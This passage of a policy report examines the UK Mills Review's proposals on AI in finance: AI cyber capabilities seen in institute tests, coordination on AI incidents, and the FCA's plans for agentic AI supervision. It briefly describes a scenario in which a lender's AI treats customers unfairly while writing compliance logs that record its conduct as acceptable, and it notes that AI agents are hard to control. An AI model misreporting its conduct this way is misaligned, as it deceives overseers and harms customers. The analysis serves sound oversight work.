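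Later results weakened some of this reassurance. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the rise from three to six on the company network was more than luck, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results are still weak evidence about a large bank.

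On the whole, the tests fit Mills's view that AI mostly exploits existing weaknesses faster. UK Finance (2026) read the Bank's July stability report similarly, saying that cyber risk isn't new but AI could change its speed, scale and economics. This view is incomplete, though, because Mythos Preview can also find flaws that nobody knew about. Installing every available update doesn't protect a bank against those, and if the flaw is in software that most banks use, most banks are exposed at once.

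### Faster repairs and unequal defences

Defenders and attackers often race to use the same information. When a software company publishes a fix, criminals can study it to find the flaw it repairs. If that takes them 20 days and a bank needs 14 days to test and install the fix, the bank finishes with six days to spare. If AI cuts the criminals' time to two days and the bank still needs 14, the bank is exposed for 12 days.

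Banks need to get faster at both testing and installing fixes, because testing them less carefully to save time can also cause harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. AI can help with both tasks, and a firm can limit the damage from a mistake in either by dividing its systems into separate sections.

In July the Bank of England reported "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities" (quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*). It told firms to act on a joint statement it had issued with the FCA and others in May, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). It also announced that the Bank and the PRA would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. The consultation could lead to firmer requirements than the observations the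 FCA published in September.

By November the Bank of England was also concerned about AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that both have become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. Open-weight models matter because a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model from criminals who have already downloaded it.

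Access to the best defensive models is uneven. McCann (2026) reports in *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* that Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Mills thought only the very largest financial firms could make use of it, and wanted firms, regulators and their partners to have many of the same capabilities as attackers.

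A small building society still benefits when Microsoft uses the model to find and repair a flaw in Windows, because every customer receives the repair. Sharing a supplier can therefore spread protection as well as failure. But Microsoft won't check the society's own mortgage system or notice that a former employee's account is still open. For that, the society may have to wait until a similar model goes on general sale, and criminals may have one by then too. Regulators could shorten the wait by asking developers to let a trusted security company use the model to test small firms' systems. The largest banks would have a reason to help pay for this, since they exchange payments and data with smaller firms every day.

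### A joint plan for AI incidents

Mills's second recommendation is that the FCA consider strengthening coordination at home and abroad. He argued that the UK needs this more because it has neither an AI regulator nor an AI law. Most of this coordination would use existing institutions, and he sorted the domestic work into three areas.

| Area | Who would work together | What Mills wanted |
|---|---|---|
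| Risks centred on finance | The FCA, the Bank, the PRA and industry, with the Ombudsman and other bodies on complaints and conduct | Check that existing committees leave no gaps, and consider a more formal way to view risks across the sector |
| Fraud, financial crime and cyber | The FCA, law enforcement, other agencies and private companies | Share intelligence earlier, agree common warning signs and build a closer relationship with the AI Security Institute |
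| Consumers, data and competition | The FCA, CMA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator | Coordinate more closely on AI agents, complaints and the power of platforms |

Mills also suggested merging overlapping agendas. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because the authorities already have many forums and another committee could slow decisions that must be made within hours.

Mills wanted the FCA to do more internationally through the FSB, IOSCO and the G7's group of cyber experts. A British regulator can't inspect an American model developer on its own, and a fault in a popular model would affect several countries at once. He acknowledged that countries are diverging on AI policy and that the international bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. In 2026 they produced more modest material, including an IOSCO toolkit for supervisors and draft FSB guidance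 on sound practices for adopting AI.

The most specific proposal is a joint response plan for AI incidents that affect many firms. It would set out when to escalate a problem, who does what and how the authorities communicate. The authorities would rehearse it with their foreign counterparts. The UK already has an Authorities Response Framework for major operational disruptions, and an industry group that prepares for them. Mills thought both were helpful, but that AI incidents might involve more organisations and do widespread harm without threatening the financial system.

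The case of the five lenders shows why a separate plan could be worthwhile. Nothing has gone offline, so a procedure designed for outages might never start. The FCA is responsible for how the lenders treat applicants, the data protection regulator is responsible for their use of personal data, and the AI Security Institute may understand the model best. Somebody has to decide whether the lenders should go back to the earlier version of the model, and whether the supplier must tell its other customers. If all five lenders switched the model off at once, they might have to stop lending for several days, which could hurt more people than the fault did.

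Parts of the wider recommendation are in place. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA have signed an agreement with the EU's supervisory authorities to share information about critical third parties, according to RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*. The AI Consortium planned to report later in 2026 on risks including concentration among model providers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) in April. In August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance officials that AI could make cyber attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

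Much of this began before Mills reported or would probably have happened anyway. As of 5 December, the authorities do not appear to have published a response plan for AI incidents. They could start on one without new powers. They could agree who would lead if a faulty model update harmed customers at several firms, and ask the main AI developers for a contact who can say, at any hour, which firms are running that version.

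## Whether the regulator should supervise with AI

Mills's sixth recommendation is that the FCA consider using AI itself to find incidents sooner and get through routine work faster. The tools would cover authorisation, supervision and enforcement, and Mills called the result an "agentic supervisory model".

### From periodic returns to constant monitoring

As Mills described it, a firm currently works out what the rules require, assembles evidence and submits returns or reports. Supervisors compare these with what they expect, ask follow-up questions and decide whether to take the matter further. The process happens in episodes and mostly concerns one firm at a time.

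In the new model, AI agents would sort firms' submissions by urgency, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for more information and log unresolved issues. Other tools would monitor complaints, prices and Consumer Duty outcomes across many firms in near real time, and search for misleading promotions. Eventually, an FCA agent might question a firm's agent directly. Slaughter and May called the idea "an intriguing look into the future", though the FCA has already started on the simpler parts.

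Constant monitoring could reveal harms that no single firm can see, such as the five lenders' extra refusals of people with irregular incomes. The FCA supervises about 42,000 firms, so it can rarely look closely at most of them. Mills also expected faster authorisation to help new firms grow, which would serve the FCA's secondary objective.

### A faulty update at ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders use the same software to set repayment plans for customers in arrears. On 1 March the supplier updates the software's model, which now underestimates household bills and so sets some repayments too high. Each lender agrees 1,000 plans a month. Normally 100 of those customers miss their first payment, but after the update 112 do.

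A lender would see a figure that high by chance about one month in nine, so its managers have little reason to investigate. Across all ten lenders, missed payments rise from 1,000 to 1,120, an increase that would happen by chance roughly one month in 20,000. The table uses invented dates to show how the case might unfold.

| Step | Periodic supervision | Supervision with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
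| Noticing the problem | Half-yearly returns arrive in August and show slightly worse arrears | Monthly figures in early April show the rise across the ten lenders |
| Finding the cause | In September a supervisor questions two lenders, and both blame the cost of living | An agent finds that all ten use the same software and that other lenders' figures are steady |
| Asking questions | In October one lender mentions the update, and the supervisor writes to the other nine | The agent drafts questions for all ten, and a supervisor corrects and sends them |
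| Putting it right | The lenders restore the old version at the end of October | The lenders restore it at the end of April |
| Extra customers who miss a first payment | About 960 | About 240 |

The example makes the new model look better than it should, because it assumes that the FCA knows which lenders use the software and receives the right figure every month. With that information, the FCA could detect the rise using a spreadsheet. AI would help more with the later steps, such as reading the lenders' documents, finding the supplier they share and drafting the questions.

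Improving the data should therefore probably come before improving the agents. Mills partly accepted this, writing that the model depends "less on technology alone" than on how supervision adapts. He recommended a detailed study of the data that the FCA's agents and firms' agents would need to understand one another. If that proved too ambitious, the FCA could introduce communication between agents case by case.

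### The limit at level 4

Mills wanted the FCA to develop its AI to the consultant and approver levels of his autonomy spectrum (levels 3 and 4), "not Observer". At the consultant level, an agent could link evidence from the ten lenders and propose questions. At the approver level, it could prepare the formal request for a supervisor to approve. People would still make every decision on intervention and enforcement.

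This limit is easier to apply to actions than to monitoring. A supervisor can reject a request an agent has drafted but can't review a problem it never raised. If a tool examines 10,000 patterns overnight and flags 20, it has in effect dismissed the other 9,980 without human review. That is close to level 5, even if a person approves everything that follows. The FCA could keep some control by having staff investigate a random sample of what the tool dismissed.

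Mills also wanted AI to automate routine, lower-risk processes but did not specify whether a person would approve each one. A reminder about a late return hardly needs approval. A complaint about a small broker is less clearly low-risk, because it may be the first sign of a fraud.

### What the FCA already does

Much of this work began before Mills reported. In March 2026 the FCA announced that it was building an AI tool in-house to speed up authorisations, with its people "remaining at the heart of decision-making". Its 2026/27 work programme also includes using generative AI to review documents from firms and, after successful testing, rolling this out across authorisations and supervision. Jones (2026) reported in *FCA programme reveals 1% rise in fees and new AI authorisation tool* that the FCA would test automated data feeds between itself and firms. These could eventually supply the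 monthly figures in the example.

When it released its annual report for 2025/26, the FCA said that AI automation had cut the time needed for simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes on average. This compares the longest time before with the average time after, so the typical saving is probably smaller than the implied factor of 40. The announcement also gave no error rate, and the change is a great improvement only if the decisions are as good as before and staff don't later have to reopen many of the cases.

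AI has not yet made the FCA smaller. Its group headcount rose from 5,379 to 5,510 in the year to March 2026, according to Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510*, and staff costs rose from £511.8 million to £539.7 million. Data, technology and innovation employed 578 people, about a tenth of the total. Supervision, policy and competition together employed 1,811. Even if all of them were supervisors, there would be only one for every 23 firms. The authorisations team shrank from 737 to 702, but the new tool can't explain the fall because the FCA was still developing it.

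### Poor data and false alarms

Firms' figures are useful for spotting patterns only if they measure the same thing. If one lender counts a payment as missed after a day and another after 30 days, combining their figures could hide a faulty update or falsely suggest one. Mills acknowledged that firms would have to provide more structured, high-quality data, and that small firms might need simpler interfaces and more time to adapt. The FCA would then have better data on large firms, at least at first, and could miss a problem confined to small ones.

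The data may also come from another AI system. The consultancy Jaywing warns that a lender's AI could treat some groups of customers unfairly while writing compliance logs that record its conduct as acceptable. An FCA agent that read only those logs might miss the unfair treatment. The FCA would need evidence not produced by the lender's AI, such as complaints, missed payments or calls to a sample of customers.

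Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 42 of the FCA's 42,000 firms are mistreating customers in a particular way. A tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 38 correct alerts and 420 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be right. If the tool ran monthly and each alert took half a day to check, the checking would require about 11 full-time staff.

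The FCA could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more of the 42. It could also require two independent signs of trouble, such as rising complaints and worsening arrears. A lender that expects questions after every unusual month may well avoid trying anything new. Mills wanted the FCA to set its tolerances carefully so that closer monitoring would not discourage firms from innovating or taking reasonable risks.

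Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. A supervisor who has found the tool's last 50 summaries accurate may not open the documents behind the next one. After 50 false alarms, she may dismiss a real one. Mills relies mostly on training, clear governance and human responsibility for decisions. These help, but human review can fail at the FCA for the same reasons as at a bank. The FCA could measure the problem by adding deliberate errors to some summaries and counting how many its staff catch.

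### Fairness to firms under investigation

A mistaken alert can harm an honest firm well before the FCA reaches any decision. A small lender might spend weeks answering questions, pay lawyers and postpone a product while it waits to hear more. A false alarm that takes the regulator half a day might cost the firm £20,000.

Formal enforcement has stronger safeguards. Before the FCA fines a firm, it must normally give reasons, disclose the evidence it relies on and let the firm respond. The firm can also take the case to an independent tribunal. These rights don't prevent an AI agent from choosing the wrong firm to investigate. It is also unclear how much the FCA would have to reveal about why a tool ranked one firm above another, particularly if its staff couldn't fully explain the ranking.

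The Post Office scandal shows the harm an institution can do when it trusts its computers. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and many of the accused had no practical way to show that the figures were wrong. Horizon was not AI, and the Post Office was not a regulator. A firm facing the FCA also has more money and better lawyers than a sub-postmaster, though a sole trader may not. Mills's rule that people make the decisions protects such a trader only if those people can check the underlying records and are willing to disagree with the AI tool.

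The FCA could also end up using the same models as the firms it supervises. If the FCA's agent and the ten lenders' software both ran on one developer's model, the agent might overlook the same household bills as the lenders' software and find nothing wrong with the repayment plans. An outage could also disable the lenders' systems and the FCA's monitoring at the same time. Building a tool in-house doesn't remove this risk, because the tool may still run on an outside model. Mills wanted the FCA's own AI to meet the standards the FCA expects of firms, which ought to include knowing its suppliers and having a fallback. For the most important checks, the FCA could use a second developer's model alongside simple statistical tests.

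### The Palantir trial

The FCA's best-known AI contract has caused a dispute about confidentiality. The Stack reported that on 30 January 2026 the regulator began a trial with the American data company Palantir to find out whether a search tool could make better use of its records on financial crime. The FCA wanted to see whether the tool could help detect fraud, money laundering and insider trading. The contract ran for three months at more than £30,000 a week, according to FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data*, which implies a total of around £400,000.

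The records are highly sensitive. Hickman & Rose's *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay in The Guardian on FCA’s AI contract* (2026) lists case intelligence files, lenders' reports of suspected fraud, consumer complaints, emails and phone call recordings. Houssemayne du Boulay, a business crime lawyer at the firm, said the contract raised significant privacy concerns. He noted that the FCA can compel firms under investigation to hand over vast amounts of material. That material usually includes details of customers and employees who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

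MPs also objected, and the FCA replied that Palantir would not have access to its regulatory intelligence (Seers, 2026, *FCA defends sharing data with Palantir to combat financial crime*). Ian Phoenix, an FCA director, said the trial did not give the company "unfettered access" and did not introduce an operational AI system. These assurances are hard to reconcile with the list of files, unless the FCA meant that its own staff would run the software and that Palantir's employees could not read or reuse the data being processed.

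TechRadar's *'Very significant privacy concerns'* describes some safeguards: the data stays in the UK, Palantir must delete it when the contract ends, and the FCA keeps the intellectual property in any insights. Critics asked why the FCA had not used synthetic data (invented records that resemble real ones). Synthetic data could have tested the tool's security and ease of use, but would have been a weaker test of whether it finds fraud in thousands of untidy files. The FCA could reasonably have started with synthetic records and then moved to a limited set of real ones.

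Some opponents objected to Palantir itself, including its work for the US immigration authorities and the Israeli military. Using another supplier would avoid that objection but would not resolve the concern about privacy. A long contract would also make the FCA more dependent on whichever company it chose, because moving years of linked case records to a new system is slow and expensive.

Law Gazette reports that Palantir hopes for a permanent contract, which could eventually cover law firms' anti-money-laundering data. If Parliament passes the necessary legislation, the FCA expects to take over supervising about 60,000 legal, accountancy and similar businesses in stages from late 2028, so much more would be at stake than in the three-month trial. As of 5 December 2026, the FCA does not appear to have published the trial's results or announced a permanent contract.

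### What other regulators have built

Other authorities also use AI mainly to help their staff read and search. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has a tool called Heimdall that reads banks' questionnaires about proposed directors and flags points for supervisors to check. Its Athena tool searches and classifies supervisory documents. Singapore's central bank has developed a system called Apollo that estimates how likely a set of trades is to be market manipulation. People still decide what to do, so none of these tools goes beyond the limit Mills proposed.

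The best-known results on finding patterns across firms come from Project Aurora, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In 2023 the bank reported that analysing payments across institutions could detect up to three times as many complex money-laundering schemes as separate, rule-based monitoring within each institution, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

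Those figures support Mills's claim that regulators need to look across firms, but they are best cases. The experiment used synthetic payments, so the researchers knew which ones were criminal. A supervisor looking at real payments rarely has a complete record of which ones are criminal, and criminals change their methods once they learn what the system detects. Aurora looked for money laundering, whereas a faulty repayment model would produce quite different patterns in the data.

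### Progress since July

The FCA seems more committed to this recommendation than to most of the others. On the day Mills reported, the FCA's chair linked the recommendations to the regulator's "own use of AI", according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported that the FCA said on 19 October it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervisory work, analyses firms' activities and intervenes sooner.

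Three days later, Rathi gave more detail in a speech prepared for the City of London's annual dinner. AI agents could review cases, combine returns and intelligence, and point out gaps to staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system. The draft speech gave no timetable.

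The FCA may achieve near-real-time monitoring first in wholesale markets, which the Mills Review mostly excluded. In June, Rathi said the regulator was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" there, using data sets totalling a billion rows a day. Firms already report their trades in a standard format, usually by the next working day. The FCA has nothing comparable for repayment plans or insurance claims, so the ten lenders' customers may wait much longer for the same protection.

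As of 5 December, the FCA does not appear to have published a plan with dates for the new model or the results of its document-review tests. It could start by disclosing how often staff overrule its authorisation tool and how often firms successfully challenge the outcome. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would need similar figures to satisfy the FCA.
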